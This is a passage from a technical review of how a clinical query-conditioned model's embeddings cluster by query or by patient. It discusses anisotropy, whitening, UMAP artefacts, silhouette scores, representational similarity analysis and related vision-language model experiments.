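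Search performance can vary widely with the layer the embeddings come from. In *Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction* (2026), Mikkelsen tested embeddings from every layer of 11 transformer models, in 13 configurations, on searches of medical documents. Each query had one correct document among 100, and the models ranked the documents by cosine similarity to the query. The score for a query was 1 divided by the correct document's rank, or 0 if it ranked below tenth, so random ranking would average about 0.03. BGE-base, a model trained for search, scored 0.40 after its first layer, 0.11 after its fourth and 0.87 after its last. Among eight of the configurations, those that scored higher after layer 9 tended to score lower after layer 12.

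Mikkelsen also found a perfect score that did not come from learning. MedCPT, which has separate networks for queries and documents, scored 1.000 before its first layer and between 0.025 and 0.033 in the next six layers, which is no better than chance. Mikkelsen attributes the perfect score to the vocabulary vectors that the two networks share, and excludes it from the analysis. EveryQuery's same-query similarity of 1 before the first layer also results from how the model is built.

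If the embedding is read from the patient's own tokens, the same-patient mean starts at 1 instead, because the vectors at those positions are the same under every query before the first layer. EveryQuery's first two versions are bidirectional, so information about the query can reach the record's positions. If embeddings averaged over these positions still group by query, the layers must have produced that grouping, because the input vectors are grouped by patient.

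This reading should come from the second-last layer or earlier. The readout uses only the query position, so the last layer's outputs at the patient's tokens don't affect any answer and aren't trained to have any particular organisation. The test also fails on the redesign of September 2026, which puts the query after the record in a causal transformer, so the patient's tokens can't receive any information about the query. The code being asked about is also no longer part of the input, so queries about two codes with the same window and conditions give a patient exactly the same embedding.

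The position can affect other properties of the embeddings too. Mikkelsen used the language model E5-Mistral in two ways. Its document embeddings had an average cosine of 0.55 when they were read from the last token, with an instruction before the search query, and 0.75 when they were averaged over all tokens, without the instruction. Both the position and the instruction changed, so either or both could have caused the difference.

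Chandak and colleagues report no results for an untrained network, for each layer separately, or for embeddings taken from the patient's tokens. The query token's own vector seems the most serious alternative explanation, because it predicts the published result even for a network with random weights.

### A direction common to all embeddings

Embeddings often crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions, a property that researchers call anisotropy. This raises the cosine between every pair of embeddings. For example, take two perpendicular vectors of length 1. Adding the same vector of length 3 to both, perpendicular to each, raises their cosine from 0 to 0.9. If the two original vectors pointed in opposite directions, the same addition would raise their cosine from -1 to 0.8.

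Training may do little to remove such a common vector, because a readout can usually cancel it by adjusting its constant terms. Mikkelsen mentions two competing explanations for why it arises. One is that the model uses a single table of vectors for both input and output tokens, and the other is that attention concentrates on a few positions. EveryQuery's first version doesn't output tokens, so the first explanation can't account for its common mean.

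Mikkelsen measured the average cosine between random pairs of documents in three collections of 100 documents each: medical transcriptions, published case reports and synthetic notes. The table shows the figures for eight of the 13 configurations, with their search scores before and after whitening, a correction explained below.

| Configuration | Average cosine | Score before whitening | Score after whitening |
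|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.974 | 0.523 | 0.683 |
| BioBERT | 0.958 | 0.396 | 0.592 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.930 | 0.229 | 0.436 |
| BERT-base | 0.926 | 0.250 | 0.449 |
| E5-Mistral, averaged over tokens | 0.751 | 0.663 | 0.729 |
| Nomic, without its usual prefixes | 0.638 | 0.867 | 0.818 |
| E5-Mistral, last token | 0.546 | 0.318 | 0.622 |
| BioLORD | 0.300 | 0.798 | 0.777 |

The first four were not trained for search. Training on medical text did not prevent the crowding, since BioBERT and ClinicalBERT are both near the top. BioLORD, which has the lowest average, is the only model whose training explicitly encourages embeddings to spread out.

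EveryQuery's mean of 0.56 for pairs that share neither query nor patient is unremarkable compared with these figures. But the figures vary so much that raw cosines are hard to compare between models. A same-query mean of 0.82 would be very low for BioBERT, where two arbitrary documents average 0.96, and very high for BioLORD. The gaps between means also shrink as the cone narrows. If unrelated pairs average 0.96, no other mean can be more than 0.04 higher.

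Centring removes the shared direction by subtracting the average embedding from each embedding before the cosines are calculated. For EveryQuery, this would reduce the mean cosine to about 0 for unrelated pairs, 0.59 for same-query pairs and 0.36 for same-patient pairs. These figures match the shares of variance in the previous section, and are approximate because some embeddings lie further from the average than others. The same-query mean is still higher than the same-patient mean, so a shared direction inflates the published figures but cannot explain the higher similarity of same-query pairs.

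Centring removes only the average. A few directions may still have much more variance than the others and dominate every cosine. Whitening rescales the directions so that they all have the same variance. Mikkelsen used a form called zero-phase component analysis, which multiplies each centred embedding by

$$W = U(\Lambda+\varepsilon I)^{-1/2}U^{\top}$$

The columns of *U* are the principal directions of the data, *Λ* contains the variance along each, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With *ε* = 0.00001, whitening multiplies a direction with variance 0.04 by 5 and one with variance 0.0001 by about 95. A direction along which the sample doesn't vary gets the largest multiplier, 316.

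Mikkelsen's cross-validation fitted the whitening correction on 80 documents at a time and tested it on ranking others. Seven configurations improved by 0.066 to 0.304. The other six, all trained for search, got worse by 0.021 to 0.051. A high average cosine did not reliably predict that whitening would help. The last-token version of E5-Mistral improved most, although its average cosine was lower than that of Nomic without prefixes, which got worse.

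The exact gains depend heavily on *ε*. The embeddings had between 768 and 4,096 entries, but 80 documents can vary along at most 79 directions, so *ε* alone determined the multiplier for the remaining directions. When Mikkelsen tried values of *ε* from 0.0000001 to 0.01, the change in a single model's score varied by as much as 0.75, and for several models it switched between a gain and a loss. EveryQuery's roughly half a million embeddings would give a much better estimate of the variances, though they come from only 39 queries.

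Whitening is a poor way to measure organisation by query for another reason. The effects of 39 queries span at most 38 directions. After complete whitening, each of the 768 directions has the same variance, so the queries can account for at most 38/768 of the total, or about 5%. Patient effects have no such limit, because there are 15,000 patients. Whitened embeddings would therefore appear to be organised mostly by patient or by the interaction, whatever the model had learned. Whitening may improve a search engine, but centring is the better correction for this question.

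### Shared answers and base rates

Queries differ in how often the answer is yes, and training can pull together inputs that have the same answer. In the extreme case, called neural collapse, all inputs with the same label get the same embedding, and the embeddings for different labels are equally far apart. Theory predicts this for classifiers with equally common labels that are trained until their training error is almost zero. Any other similarity between the inputs would then disappear from the final layer.

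*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studied how small transformers reach this state. In its simplest experiment, each input consisted of an arbitrary number, a shade such as "dark red" and a variety of shape such as "small circle". The correct output was one of eight labels, such as "red circle". In the training signal, "red circle" had no more in common with "red square" than with "blue star".

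Zhao and colleagues compared the models' pairwise similarities with two ideal tables. One showed how many attributes two inputs shared (colour, shape or both), and the other showed only whether they had the same label. After 30 passes through the 800 training examples, the largest model's similarities resembled the table of shared attributes, and for some models the correlation peaked close to 1. By 10,000 passes this structure had faded and the embeddings mostly followed the labels. The larger models matched the shared attributes more closely early in training and the labels more closely later, so the early structure did not come from a shortage of dimensions.

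Two inputs with the same label also share both attributes, so clustering by label alone would produce some correlation with the first table. Zhao and colleagues therefore removed all same-label pairs and recalculated the correlation. It still rose early and then fell, which confirmed that the models had represented similarities between different labels. EveryQuery has the same problem, because two patients under one query usually also share an answer.

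Collapse was less complete in the more complicated experiments. In one, which used a simple artificial grammar with 100 labels of unequal frequency, the final similarities still showed structure that the labels did not explain. In another, where the correct label depended on how the input's brackets were nested, the attribute structure appeared later and remained faintly visible at the end, especially in narrow models. Across the experiments, organisation by label was generally strongest near the readout, which is where EveryQuery's embeddings come from.

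Complete collapse in EveryQuery would put every "yes" at one point and every "no" at the opposite point, whatever the query, because the model has two possible answers and one readout for all queries. This is unlikely to have happened. The model saw about 4 million patient-code pairs out of some 2 billion possible, so it is unlikely to have seen many pairs twice. Zhao and colleagues trained on the same examples up to 10,000 times and leave open what happens when a model sees mostly new data.

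Base rates could produce clusters by query without any collapse. The readout needs the risk of the event, so the embedding probably varies along some direction that represents it. In the second version's MIMIC-IV results, the listed code frequencies range from less than 0.05% to about 57%. On the log-odds scale, which suits a model that outputs probabilities, that range runs from below about −7.6 to about +0.3. Two patients whose odds of an event differ by a factor of five are only 1.6 apart on that scale. A direction that represented only risk would therefore separate rare codes from common ones with little overlap, even if the model had learned little else about them.

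EveryQuery's other output, which predicts censoring (whether the record stops early) from the same vector, pushes the embeddings the opposite way. In the first version every window is 30 days, so a patient's correct censoring answer at a given moment is the same under all 39 queries. Training therefore favours storing some patient information the same way under every query, which raises the same-patient mean.

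To control for base rates, a researcher can compare only queries that are about equally common. For example, they could keep those of the 741 query pairs in which the rarer code is at least two-thirds as frequent as the other. If base rates explain the grouping, embeddings of different patients should be almost as similar under two matched queries as under the same query, so their mean similarity across queries would rise from 0.56 to nearly 0.82. If it stays near 0.56, the clusters must reflect something else about the codes.

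Matching single embeddings by predicted risk would be stricter. For example, one could take only embeddings that give a predicted risk of about 2% and check whether pairs from the same query are still closer than pairs from different queries. This removes differences in risk between patients as well as between codes. Matching on the actual answers would be much weaker, because nearly all the answers for two rare codes are "no", even if one code is ten times as common as the other.

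If too few queries match, the researcher can instead regress the 39 query effects on the log-odds of the codes' frequencies and measure how much of the variation in the effects this explains. A variable unrelated to the queries would explain about 1/38 of the variation, or 2.6%, by chance, so the share has to be well above that to suggest that frequency is related to the query effects.

### Similar and dissimilar codes

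Because each range of a test result has its own code, some queries differ only in the range. The first version's task table includes a few of these, and the longer list in the second version has many more. One query in that list is whether a patient's venous blood pH will be between 7.24 and 7.29, and another is whether it will be between 7.29 and 7.32. It would be sensible for a model to handle these two queries almost identically.

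Near-duplicates like these make queries look less distinct because they add pairs of different queries with similar embeddings. But their effect on the averages is small. If the 39 queries were 13 groups of three interchangeable queries, only 39 of the 741 pairs would be duplicates, and the mean for unrelated pairs would be about 0.014 higher than with 39 fully distinct queries.

The uncertainty would grow much more, because the sample would effectively contain 13 queries. If all the query effects lie along one direction, the standard error of the query's part would increase from 23% of its value to 41%. Resampling whole groups of related codes, instead of single codes, would account for this. The researcher could also keep one code per test and see whether the results change.

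Two queries about the same test aren't always near-duplicates. The second version's list includes a query about a white blood cell count of at least 21,000 per microlitre, which might suggest a severe infection, and another about a count below 5,600, which might suggest a suppressed immune system. But both events require someone to measure the patient's white cells, which happens more often to patients in intensive care. If the model places these queries close together, it may have learned who gets tested instead of anything about white cells.

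A list of very different codes, such as infusion rates, diagnoses and transfers to a maternity ward, probably gives the query a larger share of the variance than a list of similar codes, such as five heart conditions. The 59% for EveryQuery therefore depends partly on the random list of codes. Calculating the share separately for laboratory tests, drugs and diagnoses would show how much of the grouping remains among codes of one kind.

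The September version can average each code's vector with those of the broader categories above it, which makes the vectors of related codes more similar. When queries use related codes as conditions, part of the similarity between the queries comes from this averaging and exists before the transformer processes them.

### Two-dimensional maps

Reducing embeddings from 768 dimensions to two loses much of their arrangement, and the way UMAP does this can exaggerate clusters. The first version's UMAP map shows separate clusters for each query, which makes the grouping look more convincing than the mean cosines do.

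UMAP begins by finding each embedding's nearest neighbours, 15 of them in this map. It then gives the link from point *i* to its neighbour *j* a weight that depends on the distance *d_ij* between them:

$$w_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(0,\;d_{ij}-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here *ρ_i* is the distance from *i* to its nearest neighbour, which therefore gets the full weight of 1 however far away it is. The method chooses *σ_i* so that every point's weights add up to the same total. As a result, points in dense and sparse regions end up with equally strong links.

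UMAP combines the weights in the two directions, then moves the points around the plane. Linked points attract each other, and randomly chosen other points repel each other. The minimum distance setting, here 0.1, controls how tightly linked points can pack. Lowering it makes clusters look more compact without changing the embeddings.

The resulting map preserves which points are neighbours, as far as a plane allows. It doesn't reliably preserve a cluster's size, density, or distance from other clusters. Two points that just missed being neighbours are treated as unlinked, as are two points at opposite ends of the data. t-SNE, an older mapping method, also adjusts the scale around each point so that all points have a similar effective number of neighbours, and it has similar limits.

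The number of candidates can also make EveryQuery's embeddings look organised by query. Each embedding has about 15,000 others from the same query but only 38 from the same patient, and only the 15 closest count as its neighbours. Even if same-query embeddings were quite dissimilar on average, a few of the 15,000 would probably be very close.

A map like EveryQuery's is possible even when embeddings of one patient are, on average, far more alike than embeddings under one query. Suppose, as an artificial example, that the embeddings of 15,000 patients under one query lie evenly along a line of length 10, and each of the other 38 queries shifts the line sideways by a further 0.02. A patient's 15 nearest neighbours under the same query are all within about 0.01, closer than any embedding from another query. The links between nearest neighbours therefore form 39 separate pieces, one per query,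 and the map would tend to show 39 clusters. But the query accounts for only 0.6% of the variance, and the patient accounts for nearly all the rest.

Each cluster on the map also contained patients from across the dataset, but this isn't evidence that the model ignores the differences between them. Every patient has an embedding under every query, so a cluster that contains all the embeddings for one query must contain every patient.

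Maps can also show clusters where the data have none. With only a few neighbours per point, a region that happens to be sparse may have few links across it, and the repulsion can then widen the gap. One check is to draw random points from a single normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the embeddings, and map them with the same settings. Any clusters in that map come from the method. Repeating the original map with 50 or 200 neighbours, and with different random starts, would show whether its clusters depend on those choices.

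A researcher can correct the imbalance in numbers by mapping the embeddings of only 39 randomly chosen patients under the 39 queries. Each embedding then has 38 possible neighbours that share its query and 38 that share its patient. The researcher can repeat the map with other sets of patients. Counting neighbours among the original 768-entry vectors is still better, because the compression to a plane cannot affect the result.

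## How patients are arranged within each query's cluster

EveryQuery's embeddings cluster by query, and each cluster contains all the patients. Patients with similar records may or may not lie close together within a cluster. If they do, their arrangement could be the same in every cluster or differ from query to query. Chandak and colleagues examined the arrangement in the second version of the model by looking at nearest neighbours and comparing tables of patient similarity.

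### Shift and rearrangement

Suppose three patients have embeddings with only two entries. The table shows their positions under a query about kidney injury, followed by two possible sets of positions under a query about heart failure.

| Patient | Kidney injury | Heart failure, after a shift | Heart failure, after a rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with kidney and heart disease | (0, 0) | (10, 5) | (10, 5) |
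| B, with kidney disease | (1, 0) | (11, 5) | (14, 5) |
| C, with heart disease | (4, 0) | (14, 5) | (11, 5) |

The shift adds (10, 5) to every patient's embedding. A is still 1 away from B and 4 away from C, so A's nearest neighbour is B under both queries. After the rearrangement, A is 1 away from C and 4 away from B, so the patient most like A depends on the query.

The shift and the rearrangement put the same three points in the heart failure cluster. The clusters therefore have the same centres and spread in both cases, and any measure that uses only the query labels gives the same result for both. To distinguish them, we have to follow each patient from one cluster to the other. The interaction component is zero for a pure shift and nonzero for any rearrangement.

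An interaction can also leave each patient's neighbours unchanged. For example, a query could rotate the whole arrangement and put A, B and C at (10, 5), (10, 6) and (10, 9). The distances between them stay the same, but the patients now differ in the second entry instead of the first. A readout that used only the first entry could tell them apart under the kidney query but not under the heart failure query.

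### Nearest neighbours

To run a neighbour test, a researcher takes one embedding, finds the other embedding most similar to it, and notes whether that neighbour has the same patient, the same query or neither. It can't have both, because each patient has only one embedding per query. Repeating this for every embedding gives a same-patient rate and a same-query rate, which the researcher compares with the rates expected if neighbours were chosen at random.

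The second version's MIMIC-IV evaluation used 800 queries (100 codes with eight windows each) and a test set of 15,059 patients. If every patient has an embedding under every query, there are about 12 million embeddings. Each shares its patient with 799 others and its query with 15,058. A randomly chosen neighbour would therefore have the same patient about once in 15,000 times and the same query about once in 800.

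The chance rate is so low that it is easy to beat. If only 1% of embeddings had a nearest neighbour from the same patient, the rate would be about 150 times chance, but the other 99% would be closest to an embedding from a different patient.

The eight windows make the test easier still. A query about a diagnosis within 1,461 days is almost the same as one about that diagnosis within 1,826 days, so a patient's embeddings for the two are probably very close. If the search includes other windows for the same code, it may find the same patient nearly every time, and we would learn nothing about different codes.

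A stricter test takes a patient's embedding under one code, searches only among the embeddings for another code, and checks whether the closest one belongs to the same patient. The researcher must first subtract each query's average embedding. Without this step, the test fails even for the pure shift in the example. A's heart failure position, (10, 5), is the closest to all three kidney injury positions, so the test finds the right patient only for A, and one match in three is no better than chance. After centring, all three patients match under the shift, and only A matches under the rearrangement.

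The first version's published means suggest that its patients would be easy to find this way. We calculate from them that, after centring, the mean squared distance is about 0.04 between one patient's embeddings under two queries and about 0.36 between different patients' embeddings.

But a patient can be easy to find under another query and still have different neighbours there. If a patient's own embedding is much closer than anybody else's, small changes can reorder the other patients without affecting the match. A more direct measure is to list each patient's 15 nearest patients under two codes and count how many appear on both lists. The count is 15 if the embeddings under the two codes differ only by a shift, and would average 0.015 if the 15,059 test patients were arranged in two unrelated ways.

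### Silhouette scores

A silhouette score measures how well a set of labels matches the clusters in the data. It compares an embedding's average distance to its own group, *a*(*i*), with its average distance to the nearest other group, *b*(*i*). *Bi-order multimodal integration of single-cell data* uses it for cells grouped by type, with a formula equivalent to

$$s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\big(a(i),\,b(i)\big)}$$

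The researcher then averages *s*(*i*) over all the embeddings. An average of 1 indicates compact, distinct clusters and 0 indicates overlapping ones, as *Single-cell resolution characterization of myeloid-derived cell states with implication in cancer outcome* explains. An embedding has a negative score if it is, on average, closer to another group than to its own.

In the example with three patients, grouping by query gives A's kidney injury embedding an *a* of 2.5, a *b* of 12.7 and a score of 0.80. The score is the same for the shift and the rearrangement because both have the same points in each cluster. Grouping by patient under the shift gives that embedding a score of about −0.4, since it is 11.2 from A's other embedding but only 6.5 on average from B's two. The score is negative even though the patients are arranged identically under both queries, so a negative score does not rule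 out patient structure in the embeddings.

Biologists have a similar problem with cell embeddings, which may reflect both the type of cell and the batch in which a laboratory processed it, much as EveryQuery's embeddings reflect both patient and query. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, found that such data typically violate the silhouette score's assumptions. They conclude that silhouette-based measures can't reliably show whether a method has removed the batch effects or kept the biological differences.

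The number of groups also affects the score, because *b* uses only the nearest other group. EveryQuery's data contain far more patients than queries, which lowers the score for grouping by patient for a reason unrelated to the model. The scores for grouping by patient and by query therefore can't be compared fairly.

Silhouette scores can also give a very different result from a neighbour test. In the artificial example from the discussion of maps, where each query's patients form one long line, every embedding's nearest neighbour has the same query. But an embedding's average distances to its own line and to the next are almost equal, so the silhouette score for grouping by query is close to 0.

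### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis compares two sets of embeddings by correlating their tables of pairwise similarities. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes its use in neuroscience, for example to compare a brain region with a computer model. The brain region's measurements don't correspond one to one with the model's units, but a researcher can show both the same pictures and tabulate, for each, how similar the responses to every pair of pictures are. With EveryQuery, patients take the place of the pictures, and two queries take the place of the brain region and the model.

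The researcher first makes a separate table for each query, with the similarity of every pair of patients. For 15,059 patients, each table has about 113 million distinct pairs. The researcher then lists the pairs in the same order for two queries and correlates the lists. Nili and colleagues recommend comparing only the rank order, because the relationship between two tables may not be linear. Spearman's correlation, *ρ*, does this by replacing each value with its rank. If no values are tied, it is

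$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_k \delta_k^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *δ_k* is the difference between pair *k*'s two ranks and *n* is the number of pairs.

In the example, the distances A–B, A–C and B–C are 1, 4 and 3 under the kidney query, so their ranks are 1, 3 and 2. The shift keeps these ranks and gives *ρ* = 1. The rearrangement changes the distances to 4, 1 and 3 and the ranks to 3, 1 and 2, which gives *ρ* = −1.

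Nili and colleagues prefer Kendall's τ_A when many pairs are tied, because Spearman's correlation can favour a crude table that contains only broad categories. Patient similarities should rarely tie, so Spearman's correlation is suitable here. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) also uses it to compare a model's caption embeddings with brain responses.

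Each query needs its own table because a shift would distort a table that mixed several queries. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) gives an example from scalp recordings of brain activity. Participants saw 55 scenes in two blocks, and any response common to one block would make scenes from different blocks look less alike. A table that recorded only each scene's block correlated with the brain data at 0.22, which was 78% of the lower estimate of the best achievable correlation. Correcting for the block component reduced the correlation to −0.01.

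A shift can distort even a table for a single query if the table uses cosine similarity. For example, if three patients have embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 0), the first patient's cosine similarity is 0 with the second and 1 with the third. Adding (0, 3) to all three embeddings changes these values to 0.95 and 0.89, so the second patient becomes the most similar to the first, although the distances between patients haven't changed. Centring each query's embeddings before calculating the cosines avoids this.

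A correlation between tables also needs a baseline. *Invariant recognition drives neural representations of action sequences* (2016) estimated the chance level by shuffling the rows and columns of its brain table. For EveryQuery, the researcher would shuffle the patients in one table, moving each patient's row and column together. Shuffling single entries would be wrong because they are not independent, and one patient with an unusual record affects more than 15,000 entries. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) also stresses this dependence.

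The noise ceiling is the highest correlation one can expect, given the noise in the data. Brain researchers need it because even a correct model can't predict every participant's table perfectly, as *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains. They often estimate an upper limit by correlating each participant's table with the average over all participants, and a lower limit by leaving that participant out of the average. *Temporal dynamics of visual representations in the infant brain* instead splits the participants into random halves, correlates the halves' average tables, and corrects for the smaller groups:

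$$\text{ceiling}=\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

If the halves correlate at *r* = 0.8, the ceiling is 0.94.

EveryQuery's embeddings have no measurement noise, so the correlation between two tables from one trained model can reach 1, and any shortfall is a real difference between the queries in that model. That difference may depend on the random start of training, which a researcher could check by training the model twice and comparing tables from different runs. If two tables for the same code correlate at 0.92 and two tables for different codes at 0.91, the code has hardly any stable effect on the arrangement. If the same-code correlation is 0.99, a different-code correlation of 0.91 suggests that the query rearranges patients.

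### Results for the second version

Chandak and colleagues found that the second version's embeddings form clusters by code. Within each cluster, the embeddings are arranged by window length, from 30 days to five years. An embedding's nearest neighbour comes from the same patient "dramatically" more often than expected by chance, and the patient similarity tables for different codes correlate above 0.9. They report these patterns in all three datasets.

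They connect the order by window with the model's predictions. An event that happens within 30 days has also happened within 90, so the predicted risk should never fall as the window gets longer, but nothing in the design enforces this. It held for 96.1% of patient-code combinations in MIMIC-IV, 94.1% at the academic medical centre and 92.8% in NWICU. A shift could produce the same result if a longer window moved all patients in the same direction and the readout gave a higher risk further along that direction.

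Chandak and colleagues interpret the results as rich structure at both scales, with the embeddings organised broadly by code and window, and in finer detail by patient. They don't report the same-patient rate, the chance rate, the exact correlations or a noise ceiling. The missing same-patient rate matters most, because a rate "dramatically" above 1 in 15,000 could be 1% or 99%.

The correlations also support a less favourable interpretation. If the patient tables are nearly the same for every code, changing the code mostly moves the patients as a group and barely rearranges them. The embeddings would have structure at both scales, as Chandak and colleagues conclude, but the arrangement of patients would hardly depend on the query.

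The first version's numbers point the same way. A patient's offset under a query is the patient's embedding minus the query's average, so it consists of the patient effect and the interaction. Only the patient effect is the same under every query, so the expected agreement between a patient's offsets under two queries is

$$\frac{V_{\text{patient}}}{V_{\text{patient}}+V_{\text{interaction}}}=\frac{0.16}{0.18}\approx 0.89$$

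We calculated the agreement of 0.89 ourselves from the published means, and rounding in those means allows anything from about 0.81 to 0.97. It also comes from a different model and is a different quantity from the correlation between tables. If the interaction is spread over the embedding's directions in the same way as the patient effect, and both are normally distributed, an agreement of 0.89 corresponds to a table correlation of about 0.79. If the patient effect lies along a few directions and the interaction is spread thinly over hundreds, the table correlation is close to 1. So a correlation above 0.9 in the second version is compatible with an agreement of 0.89 in the first.

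An untrained network would probably have a high correlation too, because it adds almost the same average of a patient's record to the embedding whatever the query. Training might therefore have started close to a pure shift and moved only slightly away from it. *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) shows how to track such a change by comparing a language model's table of word similarities at many points in training with its final table. Frequent words lost the arrangement from the random start, while rare words kept some of it. Comparing the patient tables of EveryQuery's queries with each other at several points in training would show whether they had become less similar.

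However, a correlation above 0.9 doesn't rule out rearrangement among close neighbours. A patient's 15 nearest neighbours make up about 0.1% of that patient's pairs, so they hardly affect a correlation over all pairs. A broad division between intensive-care patients and everyone else could make the tables agree even if most patients had different neighbours under each code. Nili and colleagues saw a milder form of this in simulated data for 92 images. The candidate table that fitted second best, after the true one, contained the broad categories and some detail about the animate ones, but lacked the finer structure within them.

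### Whether patients should be rearranged

There is a clinical reason to want the query to change which patients are close together, rather than only shift them all. Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, describes a 75-year-old patient who takes diuretics. The past patients who are most informative about this person's risk of kidney injury may not be the most informative about the same person's risk of heart failure. Doctors compare patients in this way, and Zheng proposes that a model should return a group of similar patients with their outcomes so that a doctor can inspect the evidence behind a prediction.

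Zheng objects that pretrained models usually measure patient similarity the same way for every task. EveryQuery's first two versions could avoid this problem, and some image-and-text models do rearrange the same inputs when the instruction changes. But if EveryQuery's queries only shift all patients together, a doctor who looked up similar patients would get the same group for kidney injury as for heart failure. Zheng's paper is a proposal and doesn't test how much the best comparison group differs between tasks.

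The ideal correlation between tables is above 0, since age and general illness matter for many outcomes. The random choice of codes probably raises it further, because many of the second version's 100 codes are infusion rates, ventilator readings or ranges of laboratory results, and most of these are affected by whether a patient is in intensive care. Nearly identical tables may be correct for two such codes.

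A model can also predict well without the code rearranging patients. In the September 2026 redesign, two codes with the same window and conditions have identical patient tables. Each code has its own readout vector, so different codes can weight different directions of the same embedding. The redesigned model outperformed the autoregressive baseline on all the clinically meaningful tasks that Chandak and colleagues tested in MIMIC-IV.

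One result from the second version does look like a failure to treat patients differently under different queries. For transfers to a postpartum ward within 1,461 days, EveryQuery's AUROC was 0.70 lower than the autoregressive baseline's. Since an AUROC can't exceed 1, EveryQuery's was at most 0.30, much worse than guessing. A model that gave sicker patients a higher risk under every query would make this mistake, because women about to give birth tend to be younger and healthier than other hospital patients. Chandak and colleagues had withheld this code from the training queries, which could explain a poor score, though an unfamiliar code would more naturally lead to a score near 0.5. Comparing the patient table for this code with the table for an intensive-care infusion would test rearrangement better than averaging over random codes, because the two queries concern such different patients.

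## What changes when the same input comes with a different instruction

EveryQuery's codes seem to rearrange patients very little, but it is hard to know how much they should. The right arrangement is easier to judge for pictures and short texts. For example, the embeddings of two red objects should move closer together when the instruction is about colour, and those of two squares should when it is about shape. Several research groups have kept an image, a video or a text the same, changed the instruction, and measured how the embeddings changed.

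### Marking the object in question

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, cut an image into patches and turn each patch into a token. A transformer then processes these image tokens together with the words. In a causal transformer, an image that comes before the question has the same hidden states whatever the question is. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) therefore put the question before the image, so that it could affect the image tokens. They studied Qwen 2.5 VL, with about seven billion parameters, and InternVL3, with about eight billion. The results below are for Qwen 2.5 VL.

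They drew images of two or three objects, each with one of six colours and one of six shapes. No two objects in an image shared a colour or a shape. Every object covered a square of 16 image tokens, so they could examine each object's hidden states separately.

Some questions asked how many objects had a certain colour or shape, some asked whether any did, and others asked which object lay in a certain direction from a landmark, such as "What shapes are above the green square?" At each layer, Song and colleagues trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from an object's hidden states whether the question was about that object. The probes did no better than chance (50%) in the early layers, but their accuracy rose and peaked in the middle to late layers.

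When Song and colleagues replaced the question with an empty text, a list of the objects in the image or a list of absent objects, the probes stayed at chance in every layer. No probe could have beaten chance on these inputs, because without the question nothing indicates which object it was about. The controls also can't separate the effect of asking about an object from the effect of mentioning it, because none of the three texts mentioned just one of the objects present. For a question about red objects, a model could simply match the word "red" to the red patches. The questions with a landmark are more convincing, because they don't name the object they are about.

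The probes detected a mark that the model adds to whichever object is relevant. Suppose this mark is always the same vector *v*, there are six questions, one about each colour, and the colours are equally common. The model then marks a sixth of the objects for each question, and marks each object for one question in six. The mark averages *v*/6 for every question and for every object, so it contributes nothing to the average effect of either, and all of its variation is in the interaction component. The model can therefore rearrange objects by adding one fixed vector, as long as it adds the vector to different objects for different questions.

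To test whether the model uses the mark, Song and colleagues changed it directly. They ran each image with two questions that differed only in which object was relevant, and took the difference between an object's hidden states when it was relevant and when it was not. They averaged these differences over many images to get a vector, which they then added to or subtracted from an object's tokens across 15 consecutive layers. For instance, if the question is how many green shapes there are and the image has one, adding the vector to a blue cross should change the answer from 1 to 2.

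Song and colleagues tried this on 1,000 questions per task that the model had originally answered correctly. The intervention changed about 60% of the counts as intended, and nearly all the yes-or-no answers and the answers about positions. Random vectors of the same length did worse. The researchers kept the strength below the level at which random vectors began to succeed, because a strong enough random vector can turn a 1 into a 0, or a yes into a no, just by damaging the object's representation.

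The vector from one kind of question usually worked for the others too, but the vector from position questions did not transfer well to counting. Vectors from the artificial images also changed the model's answers on 100 photographs. The model therefore seems to use a fairly general mark for the thing a question is about. The lower success rate for counting suggests that it does not rely on this mark alone.

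### Strengthening the attribute in question

Song and colleagues also measured whether a question changes how strongly an object's tokens represent its colour and shape. For each attribute *a*, such as "square", they computed a direction from images with no text in front:

$$V_a=\frac{\mu_a-\mu}{\|\mu_a-\mu\|}$$

Here *μ_a* is the average hidden state of all objects with the attribute, and *μ* is the average over all objects. The dot product of an object's hidden state with *V_a*, called its projection, measures how strongly the hidden state represents the attribute.

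They then put one of three texts before each of 5,000 images: an instruction to focus on shape, an instruction to focus on colour, or a neutral description of the objects. Compared with the description, the shape instruction raised each object's projection onto its own shape and hardly changed its projection onto its own colour. The colour instruction did the reverse.

A shift common to all objects can't explain this rise. The differences *μ_a* − *μ* for the six shapes add up to zero when the shapes are equally common, so moving every object by the same vector would raise the projection for some shapes and lower it for others, and the average would barely change. For the average to rise, squares must move in the square direction and circles in the circle direction, which spreads the shapes apart.

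The shape instruction also lowered the projections onto shapes that were absent from the image, compared with the colour instruction. Song and colleagues interpret this as active suppression, but the geometry alone could produce it. If six vectors of equal length add up to zero, moving one unit along one of them means moving an average of a fifth of a unit backwards along each of the others.

The instruction does not have to mention colour or shape to have this effect. In another experiment, each image had two overlapping objects, and the model was told to describe only the one in front or only the one behind. This strengthened the representation of the chosen object's colour and shape. Questions about what lay to the left or right of a landmark had a similar effect on the relevant object in the late layers, several layers after the probes could first detect the landmark. Song and colleagues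 suggest that the model first identifies the relevant object and then strengthens the representation of its attributes.

In an appendix, they compared whole tables of similarities. They used 36 images of single objects, one for each combination of colour and shape. For every layer, they averaged the object's tokens and calculated the cosine similarity of all 630 pairs of images, once after a question about shape and once after a question about colour. They then correlated each table with two hypothesis tables. In one, the 90 pairs with the same shape were set to 1 and all others to 0. The other was built the same way for colour.

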